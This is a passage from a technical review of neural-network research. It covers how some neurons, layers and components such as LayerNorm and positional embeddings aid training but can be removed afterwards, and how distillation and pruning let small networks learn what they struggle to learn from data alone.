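This takes four neurons, including one that supplies the constant 1. Training had made more than 99 percent of the neurons removable, but it had not reached the smallest solution.

The earlier subnetwork may do more than memorize. In a separate experiment on modular addition, Merrill and colleagues found that before grokking, a transformer could already answer a new sum if it had seen the same two numbers in the opposite order. The transformer had therefore learned that order doesn't matter before it learned how to add.

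Merrill and colleagues did not remove the large subnetwork during training, so they did not test whether the small one needed it. The two subnetworks consist mostly of different neurons, so one probably did not turn into the other. Memorization can't be a general requirement for learning parity, though, because Barak and colleagues' networks learned it from a constant stream of new examples.

### A temporary strategy that gets help from its successor

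Transformers can pick up a pattern from examples in their input without changing their weights, which is called in-context learning. In some small transformers, this ability appears early in training and later fades. Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2025) investigated why in *Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning*.

Researchers trained transformers with two attention layers to label handwritten characters. Each input contained two characters with their labels, then a third character of the same type as one of the first two. The network could copy the label from the matching example, or it could memorize the label for each type of character, since these labels stayed the same throughout training.

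Swapping the labels reveals which strategy a network uses. Suppose A always had the label 24 during training and B always had 25. The test input labels A as 25 and B as 24, and the network has to label A. A network that copies from the example answers 25, and one that relies on memory answers 24. The networks mostly copied at first and relied on memory later. Their final strategy was a hybrid that recalled the right label but worked only if that label appeared somewhere in the input.

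The two strategies share the second layer, which copies a label to the output. Singh and colleagues replaced the second layer's weights at earlier points in training with its final weights. After the layer had first formed, this barely changed the network's behaviour. The switch between strategies came from the first layer, which at first passed information from each character to the label after it and later stopped.

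It would be natural to guess that the early strategy prepares the way for the later one. The experiments showed help in the opposite direction:

- With data that only in-context learning could solve, networks learned very slowly. They learned quickly when Singh and colleagues gave them a fixed second layer from a network that had already settled on the hybrid strategy.
- That second layer had previously served in-context learning, which might explain why it helped. So they also took second layers from a network trained only on data that the hybrid strategy could solve. Those from between about 10 and 32 million training sequences still helped, but earlier and later ones did not.

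A half-developed hybrid strategy therefore makes in-context learning easier to acquire. But the hybrid strategy doesn't require in-context learning first. It also formed on data where in-context learning was useless, and even a one-layer network can learn it.

A simple mathematical model reproduces this pattern. In-context learning and the hybrid strategy each need three parts, two of which they share. The network learns the third part quickly for in-context learning and slowly for the hybrid strategy, and a penalty discourages it from keeping both third parts. The quick part grows first and helps reduce the loss. It then shrinks to zero as the slow part develops, because the model gives the hybrid strategy a slightly lower final loss.

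After the switch, the real transformers still used their second layer, and their first layer was hard to remove. Cutting off the first layer's influence on where the second layer attends lowered accuracy from 98.7 to 57.5 percent, where guessing would give 50. A one-layer network can do the same task, but this network depends on its first layer. That dependence may be left over from the earlier strategy, although it might also have developed for other reasons.

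But structures that form early don't always fade. *Features have life history. And we should care* (2026) studied features, or recurring patterns of activity, in a language model with 160 million parameters. Switching off 51 features that had kept a stable role through training multiplied perplexity by about 2.5. Switching off 48 features with similar final positions but less stable histories multiplied it by about 1.8. The first figure could plausibly be anywhere from 1.7 to 3.5, so the size of the difference is uncertain.

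### Removing the same neurons before and after training

*Von Economo neurons enable reliable social skill acquisition* (2026) comes closer to applying both the removal test and the from-scratch test. It simulates a network of brain cells that communicate in brief pulses. Some of them represent Von Economo neurons, large cells found in a few regions of the human brain.

When the researchers removed these neurons after training, 80 percent of the networks kept their full performance, while the other 20 percent performed worse. The same type of neuron can therefore be a temporary aid to learning in some networks and part of the final computation in others. Networks trained without these neurons learned less reliably, but those that succeeded were just as accurate.

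## Can a small network learn from a large one what it cannot learn from data?

If extra parameters help only with finding a solution, a small network might be able to copy the solution from a large network that has already found it. Distillation tries this by training one network, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. It also adds a variation to the from-scratch test. If a small network fails on the original data but succeeds with a teacher, it was large enough to compute the function, and the obstacle was learning it.

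Hinton, Vinyals and Dean (2015), in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network*, compared the method to the life cycle of insects that have a larval form for feeding and a very different adult form for travelling and reproducing. Similarly, a large network may suit training and a small one everyday use.

### How distillation works

A network that classifies images gives each class a score, called a logit. The softmax function turns the scores z₁, z₂, … into probabilities:

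qᵢ = exp(zᵢ/T) / (exp(z₁/T) + exp(z₂/T) + …)

T is the temperature, which is normally 1. A higher temperature makes the probabilities more even. Suppose a teacher looks at a photograph of a BMW and gives "car" a score of 10, "garbage truck" 5 and "carrot" 0:

| Temperature | Car | Garbage truck | Carrot |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99.3% | 0.7% | 0.005% |
| 5 | 66.5% | 24.5% | 9.0% |

The teacher's probabilities show that a BMW looks more like a garbage truck than like a carrot, which is information that the ordinary label "car" leaves out. At a temperature of 1, the small probabilities have almost no effect on training, so Hinton and colleagues raised the temperature.

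The student's loss is

−T²·(p₁ log q₁ + p₂ log q₂ + …)

where the p's are the teacher's probabilities and the q's are the student's, both at the same temperature. For a given teacher, this is lowest when the two sets of probabilities are equal. Raising the temperature shrinks the gradients by a factor of about T², and multiplying by T² makes up for this. Many researchers also add an ordinary loss for the correct labels. After training, the student goes back to a temperature of 1.

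### Early successes

Bucila, Caruana and Niculescu-Mizil (2006) used the method before it had its name. They compressed large ensembles, which are groups of models that make predictions together, into single small networks. To do this, they ran unlabelled examples through the ensemble and trained the small network on the ensemble's predictions. The small networks were often just as accurate with a thousandth as many parameters.

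In 2014, Ba and Caruana trained shallow student networks to imitate deep teacher networks. A shallow network can still have many parameters, though. *Do Deep Convolutional Nets Really Need to be Deep and Convolutional?* (2016) revisited their experiments on CIFAR-10 and gave the students about as many parameters as their teachers, because it was testing whether networks need depth.

Hinton and colleagues trained a student network that was smaller than its teacher. The teacher had two layers of 1,200 neurons and made 67 errors on the standard test of 10,000 handwritten digits. The student had two layers of 800 neurons. It made 146 errors when it learned from the labels alone, and 74 when it also learned from the teacher's outputs at a temperature of 20.

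Part of the smaller network's disadvantage when it trained alone may have come from the training method instead of its size. The teacher had trained with slightly shifted images and with dropout, which randomly switches off neurons during training to prevent memorization, while the smaller network had neither. The result therefore doesn't show that the smaller network was unable to learn the task from data.

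A second experiment shows more clearly how much information the teacher's outputs contain. Hinton and colleagues removed every 3 from the student's training images. The student still learned something about 3s, because the teacher gave some images of other digits a small probability of being a 3. At first the student misclassified 133 of the 1,010 test 3s, mostly because it assigned 3s too low a probability overall. After the researchers raised one parameter, the bias for 3s, it misclassified only 14.

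### Students that fail to match their teachers

A student with the same architecture as its teacher can represent the teacher's function. *Does Knowledge Distillation Really Work?* (Stanton, Izmailov and colleagues, 2021) tested whether the student learns that function in training.

With LeNet on handwritten digits, the student agreed with the teacher on over 99 percent of the test images when given enough training images. But with ResNet-56 on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, agreement stayed below 80 percent even when Stanton and colleagues added many synthetic images.

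Students could disagree with their teachers even on the images they had trained on, so a shortage of examples was not the main problem. A ResNet-20 student agreed with a teacher with the same architecture on 79 percent of these images after 300 passes through the data and on 83 percent after 5,000.

Stanton and colleagues then started the student partway between random weights and the teacher's trained weights:

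starting weights = λ·(teacher's trained weights) + (1 − λ)·(random weights)

With λ at 0.25 or below, the student ended in a worse part of the loss landscape and disagreed with the teacher on many images. At 0.375, it reached the teacher's solution and agreed with the teacher almost perfectly. Nye and Saxe had found the same pattern with hand-built solutions, which training could reach only when it started near them.

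Starting from the teacher's *initial* weights gave 77 percent agreement on test images, the same as starting from fresh random weights. A lottery ticket can relearn the full network's solution from its early weights, but a ticket also has a mask taken from the trained network.

A student network can perform well without copying its teacher exactly. When the two had the same architecture, the student was sometimes more accurate than the teacher, which would be impossible if it had copied every answer. But the experiments show that training can fail to find a solution that is known to exist, even when the student has detailed targets and enough capacity.

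### What a half-trained teacher reveals

A teacher that has mastered sparse parity gives the student no new information, because its answers match the original labels. The student still has to discover which bits matter, and no single bit helps predict the answer. Panigrahi, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Progressive distillation induces an implicit curriculum*, write each bit as 1 or −1, so the parity of three relevant bits is x₁x₂x₃. If x₁ is 1, this product is as likely to be 1 as −1.

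A teacher that hasn't finished learning can be more helpful. Suppose its output is

0.2x₁ + 0.2x₂ + 0.2x₃ + 0.4x₁x₂x₃

Multiplying this output by x₁ and averaging over all inputs gives 0.2, while doing the same with an irrelevant bit gives 0. The student can therefore identify the relevant bits one at a time, without testing combinations of them.

Panigrahi and colleagues used this in progressive distillation, in which the student learns from a series of checkpoints, copies of the teacher saved at different points in its training. Their inputs had 100 bits, six of which mattered. The teacher had 50,000 hidden neurons and the student had 100. The teacher's accuracy stayed low for almost ten million steps and then rose quickly.

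Each student trained for a million steps on a teacher checkpoint from the start, middle or end of this rise, and then on the final teacher. Only the student that began with the middle checkpoint, from step 10.2 million, reached 100 percent accuracy. At that step, the teacher's outputs were strongly correlated with the six relevant bits, but these correlations faded as the teacher continued to train.

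Panigrahi and colleagues set the teacher's temperature close to zero, which meant the student trained on little more than the teacher's chosen answers. The benefit here therefore didn't come from softened probabilities. Correct answers are not correlated with any single bit, so all of the correlation in the teacher's answers must have come from its mistakes.

### Why two checkpoints need fewer examples

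Panigrahi and colleagues also proved a bound for a student with about 2ᵏ neurons, where k is the number of relevant bits and d is the total number. Ignoring constants and logarithmic factors, a student that learns from an intermediate checkpoint and then a final one can reach a loss of ε with about

k³ + 2ᵏd²/ε²

examples. The k³ comes from finding the relevant bits. At the intermediate checkpoint, the teacher's outputs have a correlation of at least about 1/k with each of them. It takes about 1/c² examples to tell a correlation of size c from chance, which gives k². The number of examples must also grow with the logarithm of the student's width, which adds another factor of about k. The rest of the formula is the cost of learning to compute the answer once the relevant bits stand out.

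A student with only the final teacher could treat the teacher's outputs as ordinary labels, but training on them with noisy gradients requires about d^(k−1) examples. It could instead look for any correlation with single bits that remains in those outputs. If the teacher's loss is about ε, this correlation is at most about ε, and detecting it takes at least 1/ε² examples.

For six relevant bits out of 100, d^(k−1) is ten billion and k³ is 216. The comparison most favours two checkpoints when the final teacher is much more accurate than the student needs to be, because the final teacher's outputs then contain almost no leftover correlation.

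The proof assumes large batches of examples with little noise in the gradient, while the experiments used one example per step. The experiments also measured how quickly students learned, so they don't prove that a network with 100 neurons could never learn this parity from labels. Barak and colleagues' narrow networks learned easier parities without a teacher. Still, a network with 100 neurons can evidently compute the function, and information from a network 500 times as wide let it learn the function quickly.

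Progressive distillation also helped with language. Panigrahi and colleagues trained transformers to fill in missing words in sentences from an artificial grammar, using teachers with 32 attention heads per layer and students with 8. The most useful checkpoint came from the middle of the steepest fall in the teacher's loss, when the teacher's predictions depended most on neighbouring words. Students trained with such checkpoints later made better use of longer contexts. The method also improved a small model's accuracy on text from Wikipedia and books. But nobody knows exactly which features matter in real language, so the explanation is less certain there than for parity.

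### Recovering a small network from several large ones

Large students can also help to find a small network. Martinelli, Şimşek and colleagues (2024), in *Expand-and-Cluster*, tried to recover a teacher's weights from its outputs. Their method has four steps:

1. **Expand:** try wider and wider students until training on the teacher's outputs brings the loss close to zero.
2. **Train:** train several students of that width from different random starts.
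3. **Cluster:** compare the input weights of all the students' neurons, keep the ones that recur across students, and merge each group into a single neuron.
4. **Fine-tune:** train the resulting small network a little more.

For a network with several hidden layers, they train students and cluster neurons again for each layer, starting from the input.

Clustering works because a student with zero loss must represent every teacher neuron at least once. The student's other neurons can be extra copies, or form groups that cancel out or add something simple that another part of the network corrects. Suppose the teacher has neurons A and B. One student might contain A twice, B once and a cancelling pair in direction C. Another might contain A once, B twice and a cancelling pair in direction D, so the two students would share only A and B.

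With relu, a student can use a neuron that points in the opposite direction from the teacher's and correct the difference with a linear function, since relu(−z) = relu(z) − z. Expand-and-Cluster therefore also calculates the linear function that makes the recovered neurons match the students' outputs.

Martinelli and colleagues compared this with direct training on a deliberately difficult teacher with four hidden neurons. None of the 20 students with four neurons reached zero loss. But when they trained students with 8, 16 or 32 neurons and then merged neurons, they recovered a four-neuron network with zero loss to within the computer's precision.

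This is unusually direct evidence that some neurons are needed for learning but not for the final computation. The recovered network has the same number of neurons as the students that failed, but its weights came from the wider students, and direct training did not find them. However, direct training was tried only 20 times, so its true success rate at width four could still be as high as about 15 percent.

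With students four times as wide as their teachers, the method also recovered 118 of 150 other artificial teachers. Of the recovered networks, 111 had exactly as many neurons as the teacher, and the other seven had up to four extra. Recovery was harder when the teacher had many neurons for each input dimension, because the wide students then took longer to reach a low loss.

Martinelli and colleagues next tried teachers that had learned to classify images. The table shows some of the results, again with students four times as wide:

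| Teacher's task | Activation function | Teacher's hidden neurons | Size of recovered layer relative to teacher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | Tanh | 128 | 1.04 |
| Handwritten digits | Relu | 64 | 1.12 |
| Pictures of clothing | Softplus | 64 | 1.28 |
| CIFAR-10 | Softplus | 64 | 1.06 |
| CIFAR-10 | Relu | 64 | 1.92 |

The method doesn't always remove the surplus, and the relu network for CIFAR-10 was still almost twice as large as its teacher at the end. It did better on a handwritten-digit teacher with three hidden layers of 30 neurons, which it recovered with only four extra neurons. The loss was about a thousandth of what networks of similar size reached when trained from random weights.

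Martinelli and colleagues applied three pruning methods to the wide students with a similar amount of computation, but none could shrink the students to the teacher's size while keeping the loss low. Two of the methods remove individual weights, which can leave whole redundant neurons in place.

But Expand-and-Cluster requires extremely low losses, which take a lot of computation to reach, so the experiments used only small networks. It also needs the teacher's numerical outputs, not just its preferred answer. The researchers also knew that a small network existed, because they had started with one.

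### Narrow skills that need broad training

A small specialist network may need help learning a task even if it has enough parameters to perform it. In *On the creation of narrow AI*, Michaud, Parker-Sartori and Tegmark (2025) created a set of parity tasks that build on one another. Each input has 64 ordinary bits and four control bits. When one control bit is on, the correct output is the parity of four particular ordinary bits. When all four are on, it is the parity of all 16 relevant bits.

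They trained networks with two hidden layers of 128 neurons in two ways:

| Training examples | Networks that learned the 16-bit task |
|---|---|
| The 16-bit task and all four 4-bit tasks | 27 of 40 |
| Only the 16-bit task | 0 of 40 |

Each run used up to two billion examples, but most successful networks needed at most about 200 million. The networks trained on one task saw at least as many examples of it as the others did, so they did not fail for lack of relevant data.

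Michaud and colleagues suggest that the first hidden layer learns the four small parities and the second combines them. The parity of 16 bits is the parity of four 4-bit parities, so once a network has learned those four, it has only another small problem to solve. Networks with one hidden layer learned more slowly, and 19 of 40 succeeded, which fits this explanation.

The successful and unsuccessful networks had the same architecture, so the broader training data made the difference. The simple tasks probably help much as Panigrahi and colleagues' intermediate checkpoints do, by giving the network an easier target first. Michaud and colleagues admit that their task is contrived. They note that many specialized systems learn well from narrow data, and that a self-driving car doesn't have to train on a broad collection of text.

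### Why pruning beat distillation in these tests

If a skill requires broad training, one way to get a small specialist is to train a general network and then prune or distil it. Michaud and colleagues compared the two methods on handwritten digits, using a general network with two layers of 1,200 neurons and requiring the small networks to recognize even-numbered digits with 97 percent accuracy. For any given size, pruning and retraining needed fewer examples than distillation. It could also produce smaller networks than distillation or training from labels, neither of which could reliably reach the required accuracy with fewer than 25 hidden neurons.

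They then tried to make small language models that specialize in Python code. They pruned a Llama model with about a billion parameters and retrained it. They also distilled a Llama model with eight billion parameters into new networks that started from random weights. Pruning again reached a given loss with fewer parameters and less data than distillation.

After some retraining, models that had lost randomly chosen parts performed about as well as models that had lost the parts with the least estimated effect on Python. The explanation is therefore probably not that pruning keeps the parts of the network that handle Python. Michaud and colleagues conclude that the relevant features are spread across the network, or at least that these estimates can't locate them.

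A simpler explanation is that the pruned model began with trained weights and the distilled one did not. Michaud and colleagues cite earlier work in which training a student on ordinary text before distillation substantially improved it. Their comparison therefore shows an advantage of pruning for anyone who already has a general model, but it doesn't isolate the value of learning from a teacher's outputs. They also didn't adjust the training settings for each size of language model, so some results could probably improve.

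Pruning and distillation can also be combined. Ghita, Desai and Boier (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Task-Specific LLM Distillation*, pruned language models and retrained them for finance by distillation. As the models shrank, their performance on financial tasks fell predictably, but their general knowledge collapsed much sooner. Training on written-out reasoning restored some of that knowledge.

### When is distillation worth the computation?

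For language models, distillation seems to save computation without letting small models reach better solutions. In *Distillation Scaling Laws*, Busbridge, Shidani and colleagues (2025) trained students and teachers with 143 million to 12.6 billion parameters on up to 512 billion tokens. They found that a student can't reach a lower loss through distillation than through ordinary training when both methods have enough data or computation.

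With a limited budget, distillation can be better, but the result depends on who pays for the teacher:

- If a suitable teacher already exists, distillation wins up to some amount of computation. This threshold is higher for larger students.
- If someone has to train a teacher just to produce one student, ordinary training always gives a better student for the same total cost.
- If one teacher serves many students or has other uses, distillation may be cheaper overall.

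Companies that train families of models are often in the third situation. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) notes that developers increasingly use distillation to train the best small language models.

A better teacher can also produce a worse student, which researchers call the capacity gap. Busbridge and colleagues found that the teacher's size and training data affect the student only through the teacher's loss. As the teacher's loss falls, the student's loss falls at first and later rises, and this rise can occur even when the teacher is no larger than the student. They attribute the rise to a difference in learning ability between the two networks, which includes both the functions a network can represent and how well training can find them.

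Later results fit this pattern. *Scaling Properties of Same-Family On-Policy Distillation* (Lu and Liu, 2026) reports that small or undertrained teachers can improve larger students, while the benefit from stronger teachers levels off or reverses. But a weak teacher can hold its student back. In one test from *Strong Teacher Not Needed?* (2026), the teacher scored 32.4 percent on HellaSwag and its student scored 47.5 percent, below the 51.1 percent from ordinary training.

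Researchers still disagree about why distillation works. Hinton and colleagues emphasized the softened probabilities, but Busbridge and colleagues got the best students at a temperature of 1, and Panigrahi and colleagues' students learned parity from a teacher with almost no softening. The useful information probably differs from task to task.

### Turning a network into a program

Michaud, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *Opening the AI black box*, went further and replaced the student with a short Python program. Their method, MIPS, analyses the internal state that a recurrent network carries from one item of a list to the next.

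MIPS first looks for the smallest network that can learn a task perfectly. At each size it tries, it trains networks from five random starts and accepts the size if at least one succeeds. The smallest size it accepts may still be larger than the minimum. MIPS then simplifies the weights without changing what the network computes, and groups the network's internal states into clusters. If the clusters correspond to bits or whole numbers, MIPS searches for short formulas that describe how they change and writes the formulas as code.

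When a network had learned to add binary numbers, for example, its internal states formed four clusters, one for each combination of the answer's current digit and the carry. MIPS turned the network into the method taught in schools, which adds the two digits and the carry, writes down the last digit of the result and carries the rest.

MIPS produced a perfect program for 32 of 62 tasks. GPT-4 Turbo, then OpenAI's newest model, solved 30, and MIPS solved 13 that GPT-4 Turbo did not. The comparison is uneven because GPT-4 Turbo was given only two lists of ten items per task, while the networks used by MIPS were trained on millions of examples.

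The 52 percent success rate also applies only to tasks that the networks could learn, because Michaud and colleagues dropped all the others. Seven of the 32 successes were on very easy tasks, which only required repeating the current item or an earlier one.

MIPS failed on many tasks that were similar to ones it solved. For example, it extracted binary addition but not addition in bases 3 to 7. It also failed to extract programs for finding the largest or smallest number so far. Sometimes noise in the network's internal states put a few wrong entries in the table from which MIPS tried to derive a formula. In other cases, such as finding the most common number in a list, the network stored information as continuous quantities that did not form separate clusters.

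Extracting a program from a network lets researchers check much more than test accuracy. Michaud and colleagues used Dafny, a language for proving programs correct, to verify that their extracted program correctly adds any two binary numbers, including those not in the tests.

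## Which parts of the architecture can be removed after training?

Besides removing some of a network's neurons and weights, engineers can sometimes remove every component of a given type after training, such as all the normalization layers or all of a transformer's positional encodings, which indicate each word's position. Some of these components have no trained weights, so they help training through the operations they perform rather than by adding parameters.

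### Two linear layers that equal one

A linear layer multiplies its input by a matrix of weights. Two consecutive linear layers with no activation function between them compute W₂(W₁x), which equals (W₂W₁)x. After training, a single layer with weights W₂W₁ can therefore replace both without changing the function the network computes. The extra layer doesn't let the network represent any more functions, but *On the Optimization of Deep Networks* (Arora, Cohen and Hazan, 2018) showed that it changes how the network learns.

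Single numbers are enough to see why. Suppose a network computes wx, and g is the slope of the loss with respect to w. With learning rate η, gradient descent changes w by −ηg. Now replace w with the product w₂w₁. The slopes are w₂g for w₁ and w₁g for w₂, so after one step the product is

(w₂ − ηw₁g)(w₁ − ηw₂g) = w₂w₁ − η(w₁² + w₂²)g + η²w₁w₂g²

The last term is tiny when η is small. The product therefore moves as if it were a single weight with a learning rate of η(w₁² + w₂²), which grows as the weights grow. For η = 0.01 and g = −1:

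| Current value | As two factors | Step for a single weight | Step for the product |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.04 | 0.2 × 0.2 | 0.01 | 0.0008 |
| 4 | 2 × 2 | 0.01 | 0.08 |

Weights usually start near zero, so a large product has already moved far from its starting value. The extra layer speeds up further movement in the directions training has already taken.

An extra layer can help when some weights must change much more than others during training. Suppose two weights start at 0 and should reach 10 and 1, and the loss for each is a quarter of the fourth power of its error. The slope is the cube of the error, so any learning rate above 0.02 makes the first weight overshoot by more at each step. At a rate of 0.01, the second weight's error shrinks by only 1 percent in the first step, and by 0.01 percent per step once it is down to 0.1. The extra layer makes the second weight's steps about ten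 times as large once the first weight is close to 10.

Arora and colleagues tested whether extra layers speed up training, using 2,565 measurements from gas sensors and the best learning rate for each network. The extra layers made training much faster with the fourth-power loss but slightly slower with the ordinary squared error. The added layers needed only one neuron each, so going from one layer to two added a single parameter.

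A network without the extra layer can still reach the same solution, because this loss has no bad local minima. In some cases, the extra layer makes training faster.

Ding, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *RepVGG*, applied the same idea to image networks. During training, each 3 × 3 filter has two parallel branches. One is a 1 × 1 filter, which sees only the central position, and the other passes its input through unchanged. After training, both branches merge into the centre of the 3 × 3 filter. With one channel, a central weight of 0.5 and a 1 × 1 weight of 0.3, the merged centre is 0.5 + 0.3 + 1 = 1.8. (Each branch also has a normalization step, but it uses fixed averages after training and so merges too.)

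The merged networks reached over 80 percent accuracy on ImageNet, compared with about 72 percent for a modernized VGG-16. The networks differ in more than their branches, so this comparison doesn't measure how much the branches contributed.

Even training may not need the branches, since a different optimizer can have the same effect as extra weights that are purely linear. *Reparameterization through Spatial Gradient Scaling* (2023) reports that rescaling the gradients within each filter can imitate the branches' effect without adding them. Arora and colleagues matched the training curves of their deeper networks using a single layer and a modified update rule.

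### Removing LayerNorm from GPT-2

Layer normalization, or LayerNorm, is harder to remove because it isn't linear. For each token, it takes the list of numbers x that the transformer has computed so far, subtracts their mean μ and divides by their standard deviation σ, which measures how spread out they are. It then applies a trained scale γ and a trained shift β:

LayerNorm(x) = γ·(x − μ)/σ + β

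For example, (1, 1, 5, 5) has a mean of 3 and a standard deviation of 2, so it becomes (−1, −1, 1, 1) before the scale and shift. The list (10, 10, 50, 50) becomes the same four numbers. Keeping the numbers in a steady range stabilizes training.

Every part of the LayerNorm formula except the division by σ is linear and can merge into a neighbouring layer. To remove LayerNorm, researchers replace σ with a constant, its average over many tokens. The whole step is then linear and can merge too.

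Heimersheim (2024), in *You can remove GPT2's LayerNorm by fine-tuning*, found that replacing the standard deviation σ with a constant in every LayerNorm at once damages the smallest GPT-2 model beyond repair. He instead changed one LayerNorm at a time and trained the model a little after each change. The loss jumped, sometimes to around 20, and then came back down. The first token of a text has an unusually large σ, so he gave it a separate constant and removed that exception at the end.

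Removing LayerNorm took about 500 million tokens and two hours on one GPU. The final loss was 3.000, compared with 2.966 for a model that had the same extra training but kept LayerNorm. On a second text collection the gap was 0.05, which Heimersheim estimates is like shrinking the model from 117 million to 93 million parameters.

Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025), in *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, extended the method to all four sizes of GPT-2. They added a penalty that encourages σ to be similar for every token. The table compares models after equal amounts of further training:

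| Model | Training steps | Loss with LayerNorm | Loss without LayerNorm | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 300 | 3.013 | 3.080 | 0.067 |
| GPT-2 Medium | 500 | 2.739 | 2.764 | 0.025 |
| GPT-2 Large | 600 | 2.624 | 2.638 | 0.014 |
| GPT-2 XL | 800 | 2.480 | 2.505 | 0.025 |

An increase of 0.025, which Baroni and colleagues round to 0.03, raises perplexity by about 2.6 percent. The data needed also grew more slowly than the model. GPT-2 XL has about twelve times as many parameters as GPT-2 Small but needed less than three times as many steps.

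Longer training didn't close the gap, so LayerNorm seems to give the finished model a small, lasting benefit. On a broader text collection, GPT-2 XL had an average loss of 130 without LayerNorm, compared with 2.5 with it. A very small number of sequences caused the high average. Excluding sequences with tokens that never appear in the fine-tuning text, such as certain control characters, reduced the loss without LayerNorm to 2.4.

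This failure can be avoided. In *Gated Normalization Removal and Scale Anchoring in Pre-Norm Transformers*, Kanavalau, Amo Alonso and Lall (2026) faded out all the LayerNorms together instead of replacing them one by one. Their version of GPT-2 XL had a loss of 2.65 on the same broad collection, or 2.53 when they kept only the last LayerNorm.

### What interpretability methods found

Researchers who study the inside of language models hoped that removing LayerNorm would make their methods more accurate. Baroni and colleagues tested this on two of those methods.

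Direct logit attribution estimates how much one component, such as an attention head, directly raises or lowers the score of each possible next token. The estimate is approximate in a model with LayerNorm because the method holds σ fixed, but removing a component changes it. For attention heads, the average error was 49 percent of the size of the true effect in the original GPT-2 Small and zero in the version without LayerNorm.

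Attribution patching uses gradients to predict what would happen if an internal value from one input replaced the corresponding value for another. Many researchers had blamed LayerNorm for the method's errors, but the errors were just as large after it was removed. Other nonlinear parts of the transformer are probably responsible.

Removing LayerNorm also changed how GPT-2 Medium processes the first token. In the original model, the first token's activations grow to several times the size of those for other tokens, and many attention heads focus on that token. Without LayerNorm, its activations stayed at an ordinary size, and the share of heads that gave it at least 30 percent of their attention fell from 55 to 45 percent.

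The models without LayerNorm also became overconfident. GPT-2 has a few "confidence neurons", which add large numbers that hardly favour any token over another. These numbers raise σ, so the final LayerNorm shrinks all the scores. This makes the probabilities more even, as a higher temperature does in distillation. Switching off the three strongest confidence neurons increased the loss of the original GPT-2 Medium but had no effect on the version without LayerNorm. LayerNorm therefore helped control the finished model's confidence as well as aiding training.

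### Does training need normalization from the start?

Kanavalau and colleagues also removed normalization during a model's original training. They trained models with 1 to 30 million parameters on simple stories, using a multiplier that starts at 1 and falls to 0:

multiplier × normalized input + (1 − multiplier) × input with a fixed scale

Normalization was fully active for the first 5 percent of training and then gradually faded out. Removing it everywhere except before the output raised the final loss by 0.7 to 1.5 percent, compared with 0.8 to 1.8 percent when all of it was removed.

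Only the last normalization layer stops a model from lowering its loss just by making all its scores larger. This would otherwise work once the model gives the correct token the highest score. For example, if two tokens have scores of 2 and 1, doubling both raises the probability of the first from 73 to 88 percent. The layer prevents this by canceling any change in the overall size of its input. Without it, the scores grew rapidly until Kanavalau and colleagues added a penalty that kept the numbers near a fixed size.

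These experiments all start from models with normalization, so they don't test training without it from scratch. *Towards Verifiable Transformers* (2026) comes closer. It removed LayerNorm from a GPT-2-sized model during 1.3 billion tokens of further training, which raised the loss by only 0.009. A model that used a simpler substitute from the start ended with a loss 0.11 higher than the model whose LayerNorm was removed. This suggests that LayerNorm helps most during training, although the experiment tested a poor substitute rather than no normalization. Baroni and colleagues note that someone has trained a toy language model without any normalization, but they expect this to work only for small models.

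### Dropping positional embeddings

Attention compares tokens by their content, so most transformers also receive explicit information about position. The usual method, RoPE, has no trained weights. It rotates each token's query and key vectors by an angle that depends on the token's position, so the result of comparing two tokens also depends on how far apart they are.

A transformer language model can work out positions without positional embeddings because each token can attend only to itself and earlier tokens. If an attention head spreads its attention evenly, and the first token has a value of 1 while the rest have 0, the head outputs 1/i at position i. But models trained without positional embeddings consistently do worse, and *Extending the Context of Pretrained LLMs by Dropping Their Positional Embeddings* (Gelberg, Eguchi et al., 2025) explains why.

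At the start of training, all tokens have small random values and are therefore much alike, so attention spreads almost evenly over them. Averaging similar tokens produces similar tokens, so the uniformity persists from layer to layer. Gelberg and colleagues proved that the gradients that would create a preference for certain positions are then small too. In the extreme case, a text that repeats a single token gives no gradient for the weights that control attention. RoPE avoids this because, from the first training step, it makes attention depend on the distance between tokens.

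They then trained models with about 500 million parameters for 16,000 steps and removed the positional embeddings at different times:

| Positional embeddings removed | Final perplexity |
|---|---|
| Before training | 23.77 |
| After 8,000 steps | 22.42 |
| After 14,000 steps | 21.73 |
| Never | 21.72 |

This comparison is unusually well controlled because the models had the same size and the same total amount of training. Training without positional embeddings from the start raised perplexity by 9 percent, while removing them for the last eighth of training barely raised it. The model that never had them still learned, and the experiment doesn't show whether it would have caught up with more training.

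The practical reason for removing them is that models with RoPE fail on texts longer than those they trained on, where they meet angles they have never seen. Engineers can rescale the rotations, as a popular method called YaRN does, but this also disturbs attention to distant words. Gelberg and colleagues tested models on finding numbers hidden in texts twice the training length:

| Model | Numbers for several keys | Number for one key | All numbers for one key |
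|---|---|---|---|
| RoPE throughout | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| RoPE with YaRN | 17.8% | 0.5% | 14.6% |
| No positional embeddings from the start | 9.2% | 36.2% | 21.4% |
| RoPE removed after 14,000 steps | 28.0% | 41.6% | 23.3% |

None of these models trained on longer texts. Removing positional embeddings late gave the best result in every column, but starting without them came fairly close in two.

The method also works on existing models. SmolLM, a 360-million-parameter model trained with RoPE on 600 billion tokens, regained over 95 percent of its performance on standard tests within 5 billion tokens of further training after RoPE was removed. It then found a hidden number in texts twice its training length 75 percent of the time, compared with 48 percent with YaRN. The advantage was much smaller across a full set of long-text tasks, at 13.8 versus 13.1. On three such tasks, Llama 2 7B averaged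 26.1 after RoPE was removed, compared with 21.9 for the best rescaling method.

Removing one training aid sometimes required adding another. In the longer retraining runs on SmolLM, Gelberg and colleagues added a normalization step inside attention to prevent occasional instability. *Reversible Foundations* (2026), a report on training a 120-billion-parameter model, uses the same step. It schedules the removal before the final phase of low learning rates, while the weights can still adapt easily.

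### A memory operation used only in training

*The Orthogonalized Read Is a Removable Training Scaffold for Recurrent Memory* (Aquino-Michaels, 2026) describes a component that helps mainly with training, though it was meant to improve a network's memory. The small recurrent network stores key-value pairs in a matrix and must later return the value for a given key, although 80 percent of the tokens it reads are noise.

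Most runs stay at about 3 percent accuracy for a long time. Some of these then jump above 90 percent, and the rest never improve. While accuracy is low, noise dominates the memory matrix, and a few directions become much stronger than the rest. The extra operation makes all the directions about equally strong each time the network reads from the matrix. Gradients from different batches are then more similar, which makes it easier for the network to learn to read from the matrix.

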